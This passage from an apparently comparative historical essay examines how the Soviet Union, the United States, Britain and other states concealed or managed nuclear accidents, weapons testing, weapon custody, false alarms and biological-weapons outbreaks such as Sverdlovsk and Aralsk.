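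The Soviet Union denied the 1957 Kyshtym explosion until June 1989, when it admitted that a tank had exploded, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had revealed the accident in 1976 in *Two decades of dissidence*, and the CIA had known of it since about 1960. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) argues that American officials kept quiet to protect their own nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, which would mean that both rivals had an interest in concealing the accident.

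The democracies kept their nuclear secrets for about as long as the Soviet Union did, but the secrecy ended differently. Hanford's early releases stayed secret for about 42 years, the Green Run for 36 and the Windscale report for 30, compared with nearly 32 for Kyshtym and about 40 for the Techa. In 1984 Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, Washington, began writing about illness among farm families near Hanford. Her newspaper then used the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1986 the government agreed to release 19,000 pages, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission*. Soviet citizens had no such law and had to wait until Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship.

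### Criticality accidents

Plutonium and enriched uranium can start a chain reaction by themselves if enough collects in one place. An unintended chain reaction is called a criticality accident. It does not cause a nuclear explosion, but the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 such accidents, leaving out those in large power reactors. The table shows the number of accidents by country and decade.

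| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950s | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 1960s | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 1970s | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990s | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** | **19** | **8** |
| In processing plants | 7 | 13 | 2 |

(One Canadian accident in the 1950s row may date from the late 1940s.)

The United States looks more dangerous by total accidents, but 26 of its 33 happened in experiments or research reactors, where staff deliberately bring material close to a chain reaction, usually behind shielding or from a distance. Some early experimenters knew the risks. Louis Slotin died in 1946 after using a screwdriver to hold apart two parts of an assembly, a method Fermi had warned would kill him.

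A chain reaction should never happen in a processing plant. The Soviet Union and Russia had almost twice as many of these accidents as the United States, and five of their workers died, compared with two Americans. It is impossible to say how much of the gap reflects worse practice without knowing how much material each country handled.

The first Soviet criticality accident, at Mayak in March 1953, suggests that operating practice was poor. The rules allowed no more than 500 grams of plutonium in a vessel. Two operators transferred solution into a vessel that the log showed as empty but that already held 224 grams. The total reached 842 grams, and the liquid began to foam and heat up. The operators, who had no training in this hazard and no criticality alarm in the building, then pumped the solution back where it came from. Someone had decided to run the plant without alarms or training,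 but it seems that no one had weighed this danger and accepted it.

The history of this list shows how accident statistics can mislead. The 1967 and 1989 editions contained no Soviet accidents, and the 19 in the table appeared only after Russian and American specialists began working together in the 1990s. Anyone comparing the two countries in 1989 would have counted 33 American accidents and no Soviet ones.

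### Testing in the atmosphere

Five states tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980. By United Nations figures, the total yield was about 250 megatons (million tonnes of TNT) for the Soviet Union and 150 for the United States, with much smaller totals for Britain, France and China. All five put most of the danger on people with little influence over the decision to test. The United States tested in Nevada and the Marshall Islands, the Soviet Union in Kazakhstan and the Arctic, Britain in Australia and the Pacific, France in Algeria and Polynesia, and China in Xinjiang.

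The AEC preferred to run its Nevada tests when the wind was blowing away from Los Angeles and Las Vegas, so much of the fallout landed on small towns in Nevada and Utah. Officials told residents they were in no danger. They gave Kodak advance notice because fallout was spoiling its photographic film, but they did not tell parents to avoid fresh milk. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that Americans had received an average thyroid dose of about 0.02 gray from iodine-131 released by the Nevada tests, with much higher doses among children in some areas. Scientists have since estimated that this exposure would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers, most of them treatable.

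The worst American test accident was Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one lithium isotope in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Forecasters had reported the night before that winds were turning towards inhabited islands, but the test went ahead. The people of Rongelap atoll received a radiation dose of close to 2 gray before the US Navy evacuated them about two days later. The United States had moved them away before the much smaller tests of 1946, but not before Bravo. The AEC announced that the islanders were well. The accident became a scandal only when a Japanese fishing boat came home with 23 sick crewmen, one of whom later died, and Japanese newspapers reported it.

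Soviet officials gave villagers near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, no warning of their first nuclear test in 1949. Its fallout passed over the village of Dolon, where the estimated dose was around half a gray or more. Officials were more careful before their first thermonuclear test in 1953. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and his colleagues realised only late how far the fallout might spread, and the army then moved tens of thousands of people in trucks. When Sakharov worried that the evacuation itself would kill people, a marshal told him that 20 or 30 deaths were normal in military manoeuvres. In November 1955, as Restricted Data recounts, clouds over the target forced a bomber carrying a live hydrogen bomb to land on an icy airfield near a town. The test went ahead two days later, and the blast killed a soldier and a small girl.

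Both states disguised their medical research. In 1957 the Soviet authorities opened a clinic to study people exposed near Semipalatinsk, but described it as a centre for brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. According to ACHRE, a Hanford biologist pretended to be a Department of Agriculture official in 1946 so that he could measure iodine in the thyroids of farm animals without alarming their owners.

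Both armies also used nuclear tests to train soldiers. Nearly 60,000 American troops took part in the Desert Rock exercises in Nevada between 1951 and 1957. The AEC normally kept people about 11 kilometres from an explosion, and its medical chief objected when the military asked to put troops closer. The commission allowed it but left the military responsible for the troops' safety, and the military later put some volunteers within 2 kilometres. A study of about 3,200 men at one 1957 test found 10 cases of leukaemia where researchers expected 4, though a later study of about 114,000 veterans found no clear link between leukaemia and dose.

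In September 1954 the Soviet army dropped a 40-kiloton bomb at Totskoye, in southern Russia, and soon afterwards sent about 45,000 soldiers through a mock battle in the area. The men had to promise to keep the exercise secret for 25 years. No reliable dose estimates are available, so it is hard to tell whether they were in more danger than the Americans. The clearest difference is that an American agency objected, and historians can now read its objection, though it had little effect.

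The countries differ much more on compensation. Under a 1990 law, the United States had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people by 2024, including uranium miners, test participants and people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests. In 2025, 80 years after the Trinity test, Congress extended the scheme to New Mexico. A tribunal awarded the Marshallese more than $2 billion, but they have never received most of it. Kazakhstan began making small payments after independence. France passed a compensation law in 2010 but rejected almost all claims in the law's early years. China has published hardly any data on radiation doses.

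When countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere depended mainly on the arms race. Public alarm about fallout in milk and children's teeth put pressure on American presidents, while Khrushchev did not have to answer to voters. Yet the two countries paused testing together in 1958, resumed in 1961 and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests in 1963. France and China, which were behind in the race, refused to sign. France, a democracy, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China continued until 1980.

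### Four reactor accidents

The table compares the fire at Windscale with the three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations.

| | Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Fukushima, Japan, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning beforehand | Earlier attempts to release energy stored in the reactor's graphite had behaved unpredictably | The same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 | Designers knew by 1983 that an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power | A 2008 company study found that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres |
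| Pressure to go ahead | Britain wanted material for a hydrogen bomb | Commercial operation | Electricity targets, and a test that was running late | The cost of a higher sea wall, and fear of having to shut the plant |
| Concealment | The full report, for 30 years | The company played down the damage for hours | The accident for almost three days, and the design flaw for years | The company avoided the word "meltdown" for two months |
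| Harm | 100 to 240 cancers | No measurable effect on health | About 30 early deaths, and perhaps 4,000 to 9,000 or more later | One officially recognised radiation death, and more than 2,000 linked to the evacuation |
| What changed | Both reactors closed for good | New training and an industry inspection body | Engineers modified the other reactors of this type, which kept running | Japan shut all its reactors and created a new regulator |

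The Chernobyl reactor had two dangerous features. When its cooling water turned to steam, the power tended to rise, which made more steam. The graphite sections at the ends of its control rods could also briefly increase the reaction as the rods went in. Early on 26 April 1986, after operators had let the reactor become unstable, pressing the shutdown button probably helped to destroy it.

Specialists had seen warnings before the Chernobyl accident. A reactor of the same kind near Leningrad partly melted in 1975, and tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, revealed the problem with the rods in 1983. Soviet institutions kept such problems secret or did not explain them to the operators. At an international meeting in August 1986, Soviet officials put most of the blame on the Chernobyl staff, and international advisers did not assign the design a much larger share until 1992. The accident is the best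 nuclear evidence for the link that Drexel and Kelley draw between censorship and disaster, because secrecy before the accident left the operators unaware of the danger.

The same kind of failure can happen without political censorship. Operators at Three Mile Island misread a stuck valve much as operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had 18 months earlier. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer that supplied both reactors, warned in a February 1978 memo that operators might cut off emergency cooling too early. The company never passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

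The difference was larger after the accidents. Reporters were at Three Mile Island within hours, and two days after the accident the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, although confused information made the advice haphazard. Soviet officials did not evacuate Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl, until about 36 hours after the accident, and announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. They let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead. France, a democracy with a large nuclear industry, also played down the fallout that reached it, while neighbouring Italy restricted the sale of milk and leafy vegetables.

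The Fukushima nuclear plant was designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008, engineers at its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of building new defences. TEPCO passed the estimate to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about 14 metres flooded the plant. This came close to knowingly accepting the risk, although the managers maintained that the estimate was unreliable, and the courts acquitted the executives who went on trial. TEPCO had already admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records for years, which Japan's free press and contested elections had not stopped.

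### Blaming the country

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that nuclear experts protect their confidence in reactor safety by finding reasons to discount each accident. One is that the accident happened somewhere different. After Chernobyl, Western officials said that such a disaster could only have happened in the Soviet Union, with its poor designs and lack of openness. After Three Mile Island, the Soviet physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov reportedly said that it could only have happened under capitalism, where profit comes before safety. The chairman of Japan's parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed a culture of obedience.

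Experts may make similar defences, saying that people broke sound safety rules or that engineers have since fixed the flaw. Each defence can be true, but together they can explain away any accident. If analysts set aside Chernobyl as Soviet, Fukushima as Japanese and Three Mile Island as a mistake the industry has learned from, they have no severe power-station accidents left, and the record seems to show that reactors never melt down.

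This criticism applies to the regime hypothesis too. An analyst who expects autocracies to be reckless will see Chernobyl as typical of its political system and Fukushima as one company's failure, although both accidents followed warnings that had reached the right specialists. The "Made in Japan" explanation also fails to account for the Onagawa nuclear plant, which had the same national culture and regulator as Fukushima. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely, largely because an engineer had insisted decades earlier on building it on higher ground.

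Downer's argument still leaves room for differences between countries. Most Western power reactors had a strong containment building, and the one at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactivity from its melted core. Chernobyl had nothing comparable because of a Soviet decision that saved money and time but greatly increased the harm from the accident. Political explanations are useful when they identify a mechanism like this that investigators can check.

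### How far the regimes differed

The largest gap in accepted risk is in the treatment of workers and neighbours at Mayak, where doses were far higher than at Hanford and managers knew they were dangerous. Regime type is only one possible reason. The Soviet Union was also poor, had just lost more than 20 million people in a war, and was behind in the race. Britain helps to separate these explanations because it was also behind, but was a democracy, though one working in secret. It hurried at Windscale, and for years it piped radioactive waste into the Irish Sea, partly as a deliberate experiment to see where it went, according to one of its scientists in 1958. But British managers first estimated how much people could safely take in from seafood and seaweed, and set limits accordingly. They did not pour high-level waste into a river that villages drank from, as Mayak did. Stalin's government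 could do that without fearing a court or an election, but a British government probably could not have done it for long.

The three governments did not differ as much over catastrophic risks. American scientists judged on their own the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and American commanders went ahead with Castle Bravo despite unfavorable winds. Soviet leaders sometimes held back. In 1961 their designers halved the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, from 100 to 50 megatons, mainly to reduce its fallout. Khrushchev was no more willing than Eisenhower to contaminate his own country, and neither did much to protect people living at its edges.

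The democracies were more open about accidents that put the public in immediate danger, as the milk ban at Windscale and the reporting at Three Mile Island show, but they were hardly more open about slow contamination from weapons plants, which all three governments kept secret for decades.

The democracies were faster to stop reactors after accidents. Britain never restarted the Windscale reactors, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut for six years, and Japan had no reactors running for most of 2013 to 2015. The Soviet Union repaired and restarted the other reactors at Chernobyl within about 18 months, and the last of them ran until 2000. But once Gorbachev allowed protest, campaigners forced the government to cancel or suspend several nuclear projects, including reactors, between 1988 and 1991, while the Communist Party was still in power. Weapons programmes were harder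 to stop in both systems. Soviet managers mostly stopped dumping waste in the Techa River within about two years, after surveys showed how badly they had contaminated it, but they then sent the waste to a nearby lake so that production could continue.

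## Custody and alert of nuclear weapons

A state with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever its leaders order their use, and never to launch or explode otherwise. Political scientists call this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one aim usually hurt the other. Locks and separate storage prevent unauthorised use, but they make it easier for a surprise attack to destroy the weapons before anyone can fire them. Weapons on alert, ready within minutes, are harder to destroy in a surprise attack but easier to use by mistake. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) quotes the political scientist Bruce Blair, who found that American and Soviet requirements for speed and safety "clashed, especially in crisis circumstances".

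No weapon accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The evidence therefore consists of near misses, and far more of them are on record for the United States than for any other country.

### American bombers on alert

In the early 1950s, American crews usually carried a bomb's nuclear core in a separate capsule, which they would have inserted only for an attack. In at least seven accidents between 1950 and 1958, according to the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, the conventional explosive went off in a bomb with no core inside, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Engineers sealed the core inside later bombs, which made the weapons ready sooner but made safety depend on their switches.

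The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) also began keeping some armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that a Soviet strike could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. The official summary does not indicate how close one of them came to exploding. According to Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, three of that bomb's four safety switches failed, and only the fourth prevented a detonation.

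The flights went on for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain, and seven of the eleven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs exploded on impact and scattered plutonium. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Clean-up crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from Spain and some 6,700 cubic metres of ice, snow and water from Greenland.

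The people living under these flights had no vote in American elections. Spain was a dictatorship, so the villagers of Palomares could not vote out their own government either. Denmark, which governed Greenland, was a democracy with a policy of keeping nuclear weapons off its territory in peacetime. But in 1957 its prime minister privately let the Americans know that he would not object to nuclear weapons in Greenland, and Danish voters did not learn this until 1995.

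By 1966 American officials knew that bombers carrying nuclear weapons sometimes crashed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, tried to end the airborne alert flights that year, but the military kept a few going until the Thule crash in 1968. The Department of Defense attributes the end of the flights to the accidents, the cost, and new long-range missiles that could survive an attack. The United States gave up the dangerous flights once it no longer needed them, much as Hanford's managers had cut iodine releases once they were no longer in a hurry.

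The department's list includes 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980, 31 of which had happened by the middle of 1968. America's political institutions changed little over those decades, so the improvement probably came from changes in how the military moved and stored its weapons.

The list is incomplete. The Pentagon compiled it after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas in 1980, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) trace the official total from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and point out that it still omits four failed missile launches at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, in 1962. The military had a much longer internal record, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's 225-page *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*. According to the William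 J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a 1970s study found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

The Pentagon also withheld the locations of most overseas accidents for diplomatic reasons. One entry describes a bomber that slid into a weapons store at an unnamed base in 1956. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) identifies the base as Lakenheath, in eastern England. The store held three bombs, each with about 8,000 pounds of TNT, and firefighters put out the burning fuel before it set them off. The British public heard little about the accident for more than 20 years.

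### Sagan's findings

*The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) used formerly classified records on the American nuclear arsenal to test high reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology safely, against normal accident theory. The arsenal was a favourable case for high reliability theory because its managers had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid a disaster, but the records showed a long series of close calls.

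Several incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Strategic Air Command went ahead with a long-planned test launch of an intercontinental missile from California, although Soviet observers might have taken it for an attack. At a base in Montana, crews were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service. A launch was supposed to require the agreement of two control centres, but only one was ready, and the crews' workaround may have let them launch on their own. In Minnesota, a guard shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The alarm he raised set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun.

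Thule is Sagan's best example of a safety measure creating a new danger. The base's radar station was meant to warn of Soviet missiles, and SAC kept a bomber circling above so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 the bomber on this mission crashed about seven miles from the runway. If it had hit the station, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they expected to at the start of a war.

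Sagan concluded that the organisations had learned less from these events than they should have, because admitting faults threatened their interests. Borrie gives two later examples. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The government also kept the accident-prone Titan II in service longer than was safe, as a bargaining chip in arms talks. Both are fairly clear cases of officials in a democracy knowingly accepting accident risk.

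Sagan studied only one country, so his evidence doesn't show that autocracies did better. He chose that country partly because it was a hard test for his pessimism. If a professional military under firm civilian control had these problems, he expected others to have worse ones.

### Slow adoption of coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher commanders. Members of Congress who toured bases in Europe in 1960 found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

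SAC was slower because its generals feared that the codes might not arrive in time. Its bombers and missiles did not get similar locks until the 1970s. Blair, who had served as a missile launch officer, later said that SAC had set its Minuteman codes to a row of zeros, but the Air Force denied this. American missile submarines had no such lock until 1997. Britain never adopted coded locks. Its navy thought it insulting to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders. Airmen armed Britain's last air-dropped bombs, withdrawn in 1998, with a simple key.

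### Soviet and Chinese custody

Soviet leaders trusted their officers less than American leaders did. In the 1950s they kept warheads in separate stores, under special units that did not answer to the bomber and missile commanders who would have used the weapons. Early Soviet missiles took hours to prepare, and Soviet bombers did not routinely patrol with nuclear weapons on board. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a later command system whose design prevents both accidental and unauthorised launch orders. That account may be too favourable, since American officials were just as confident in their own system before researchers got into the archives.

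China went further, and for decades its military stored nearly all its warheads away from the missiles, with many of the warheads in a central depot in the mountains of Shaanxi province. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission controls the weapons. China's policy was to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so it had less need to launch quickly.

China and the Soviet Union kept tight custody of their nuclear weapons but still took risks in testing them. In October 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across about 900 kilometres of its own territory, and the Soviet Union had done something similar in 1956. When the United States tested a live warhead on a long-range missile in 1962, it fired the missile from a submarine over the Pacific.

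Low alert was also partly a result of technology. As the Soviet Union built missiles it could launch quickly, it kept them ready with their warheads attached. Since 2008, 96 percent of Russia's deployed intercontinental missiles have reportedly been on high alert, according to RECNA (2021), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Nagasaki University. China is also moving toward higher alert. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. If autocracy were the main reason for low alert, low alert would not have faded as the arsenals improved.

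Little is known about Soviet accidents except those at sea. The submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three nuclear missiles, and K-219 sank in the Atlantic in 1986 with about 30 warheads. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published an accident list like the Pentagon's. China has disclosed even less. In one of the few known cases, a pilot on a test flight in 1971 could not release his hydrogen bomb and landed with it still attached. China's custody arrangements are better evidence of safety than the lack of reported accidents, because warheads stored in mountain depots are not exposed to bomber accidents.

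### Leaders who fear their own officers

Political scientists distinguish between assertive control, in which political leaders make weapons hard to use without their approval, and delegative control, in which they rely on officers to act properly. A leader who fears a coup has reason to prefer assertive control, since a general with a usable nuclear weapon would be a dangerous rival. This implies that regimes afraid of their officers will accept less risk of unauthorised use. The contrast between Stalin's successors and the Royal Navy fits the argument well.

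Sagan makes the opposite case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, who thought that new nuclear states would take good care of their weapons because it was in their interest. Sagan argues that leaders who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty rather than competence, which makes the military worse at managing a nuclear force. The two arguments concern different risks, since a ruler may prevent a colonel from stealing a warhead but still leave it with people who can't maintain it.

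The military has ruled Pakistan directly for much of its history, and even under elected governments an army-led body, the Strategic Plans Division, guards the nuclear weapons. A military regime has no reason to lock its weapons away from itself, so the theory that governments keep tight control because they fear their armies predicts loose control in Pakistan. Yet Pakistan is believed to store warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and says it uses its own coded locks. Its generals have other reasons for tight control, including the risk of extremists in the ranks and of a raid to seize the weapons. Central control over the people who built the weapons was much weaker. A. Q. Khan, who led the enrichment programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Since 2011 Pakistan has also tested a short-range nuclear missile for battlefield use, which it would have to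 hand to field commanders early in a war.

India, Pakistan's rival, has had elected civilian governments throughout its nuclear history, and it too long kept its warheads and missiles apart. Both countries had small arsenals, little money and no need to launch within minutes. The region's most alarming custody accident happened in India in March 2022, when the air force mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India admitted the error after two days and later dismissed three officers.

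The Soviet Perimeter system is a harder case for the theory. Under tight central control, an enemy may prevent any retaliation by killing the few people able to order it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to address this weakness, and the system entered service in 1985. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it would then monitor seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the leadership. If explosions had occurred and contact was gone, duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would broadcast launch orders in flight to the remaining missiles.

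The Soviet government, known for distrusting its officers, had therefore arranged to leave the decision to a few of them, but only after three conditions had been met. Soviet leaders had rejected a fully automatic version. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in which two of the system's veterans said it was meant to restrain hotheads, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to find out whether a warning is real. On that account, Perimeter lowered the risk of a war by mistake but added some risk that the sensors and the bunker crew would both be wrong. Because Moscow kept the system secret, it could not deter anyone, and no outsider could check it for faults.

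The United States solved the same problem by trusting its commanders more. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, and for almost 30 years Strategic Air Command kept a general in the air at all times, ready to take command.

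### False alarms

Both sides' warning systems also failed, and here the two can be compared fairly directly.

| | November 1979, United States | June 1980, United States | September 1983, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent threat | A full-scale Soviet missile attack | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles, at times thousands | One American missile, then four more |
| Cause | Staff had run an exercise scenario on the live warning system | A faulty computer chip | Satellites mistook reflected sunlight for missile exhaust |
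| Military response | Bomber and missile forces went on alert | Bomber crews started their engines | No known response by the missile forces |
| Why staff rejected it | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | The numbers made no sense, and sensors showed nothing | Five missiles seemed too few for a real attack |
| When the public learned of it | Almost at once | Within days | In the 1990s |

The signals in the 1979 alarm matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles, according to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015). An emergency command aircraft took off, and three more malfunctions followed within months (Kimball, 2019). The chip fault of 3 June 1980 recurred three days later, and some bomber crews again started their engines, according to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*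 (1980). The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the defence secretary told President Carter to expect more false alerts but said that human safeguards would prevent a crisis.

In the Soviet case, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false although the computer rated it as highly reliable. Tensions were high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*) and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the new satellites, and ground radar later showed nothing.

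Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. At least three higher command levels would have assessed the warning after him. Soviet forces were also designed to ride out an attack and then retaliate. The General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary order, and nobody would have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. American forces could launch on warning, so a false alarm was more dangerous in the United States. The autocracy had the safer posture in this respect, partly because geography gave Soviet leaders too little time to rely on a warning.

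Openness also helped in the United States, where the press reported the failures of 1979 and 1980, a Senate inquiry followed, and the warning centre built a separate facility for running tests. Soviet engineers also corrected their software, but Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date. Other officers who saw this might reasonably have concluded that it was safest to pass on whatever the computer reported.

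### When rivals share safety technology

A state endangered by its rival's accidents has a reason to help prevent them. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when the United States gave such help, comparing American decisions on the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to learn about coded locks, and in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban crisis, a Pentagon official described them in a public speech intended partly for the Soviets. In the 1990s, American weapons scientists worked directly with Russian laboratories, and the United States paid for better storage, transport and accounting of Russian nuclear material.

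China and Pakistan got much less American help. American and Chinese scientists had cooperated since the political opening of the early 1970s, and Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was "eager to learn". But the Clinton administration declined to share coded-lock technology, and contacts between the weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999 after a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan about $100 million in help, such as fences, detectors and training, but not the locks. Pakistani officers suspected that American locks would contain a hidden off switch.

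Ding argues that sharing depends on the complexity of the technology and the trust between scientists. Engineers can copy a simple device from a description, so sharing it reveals little. Sharing a complex one requires experts on both sides to discuss how their weapons work, and governments allow that only where scientists already trust each other. Russian and American scientists had built that trust by the 1990s, while Chinese and Pakistani scientists had far weaker ties with American ones.

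Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was weak and friendly, which may have mattered more than its scientists' contacts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits what the United States can give Pakistan. But regime type explains the pattern poorly. The United States helped the communist Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, then refused to help communist China 30 years later, although it was on much better terms with China than it had been with the Soviet Union.

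A country can also take more risks when its weapons are safer, as in Stafford and colleagues' race model. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if they had better locks, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND sees the same problem in AI, where methods that make a system more controllable often make it more useful too. It suggests that the American and Chinese governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as how to report incidents, and begin now to build relationships they may need later.

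Those relationships are weakening in the nuclear field. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but competition between them has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI brought experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks.

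## Biological weapons programmes and high-risk laboratories

A pathogen that escapes can reach the leaders who approved the work on it. In the late 1930s Abram Berlin, a Soviet military scientist, unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine and then travelled to Moscow to report his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Kremlin then moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. This caution didn't last, and in 1954 the army took over an institute at Zagorsk, about 70 kilometres from Moscow, where scientists worked on turning smallpox into a weapon in the 1960s.

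The United States and the Soviet Union both developed biological weapons in secret. If secret programmes operate the same way under every regime, the two countries should have treated people much the same.

### Aralsk and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet army tested biological weapons in the open on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. In the testing season the wind usually blew towards a shore about 125 kilometres away, which made the site look safe.

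In the summer of 1971 a young fisheries scientist fell ill on a research ship in the Aral Sea. She went home to Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people, and gave her brother smallpox. The Soviet Union had not recorded a case for ten years, so doctors did not recognise the disease for weeks. Ten people caught it, and three of them, all unvaccinated, died. Once doctors identified the disease, they vaccinated almost the whole town in less than two weeks, and the authorities stopped nearly all travel. The authorities did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO), although international rules required them to.

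Tucker and Zilinskas published the secret medical report in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (2002). The report suggested that the scientist caught the disease in a port, but they think a weapons test was the likelier source. A retired general, Petr Burgasov, had already told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test killed civilians after a research boat came within 15 kilometres of the island, as RFE/RL reported. No record of the test has surfaced. Zilinskas's later paper dates the outbreak to 1972 and gives five deaths, but the medical report is more reliable.

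Britain came close to a similar accident. In September 1952, during a secret trial off the Scottish island of Lewis, a trawler called the Carella sailed through a cloud of plague bacteria. The navy followed the ship to see whether anyone fell ill, but did not warn the crew. Nobody fell ill, and the government kept the incident secret for decades.

Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, had a military plant that produced anthrax. In April 1979 spores escaped from the plant. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites people from the programme who said this happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

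*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified the source by mapping where 66 victims had probably spent their days that week. Fifty-seven of them fell in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the plant. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims had come into the area only for army reserve classes, which began on 2 April. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

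Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths. The Soviet account gave 64, and an official list used to compensate families has 68 names. Tucker and Zilinskas put the toll at 85 or more. The KGB took the hospital records, so nobody can settle the number.

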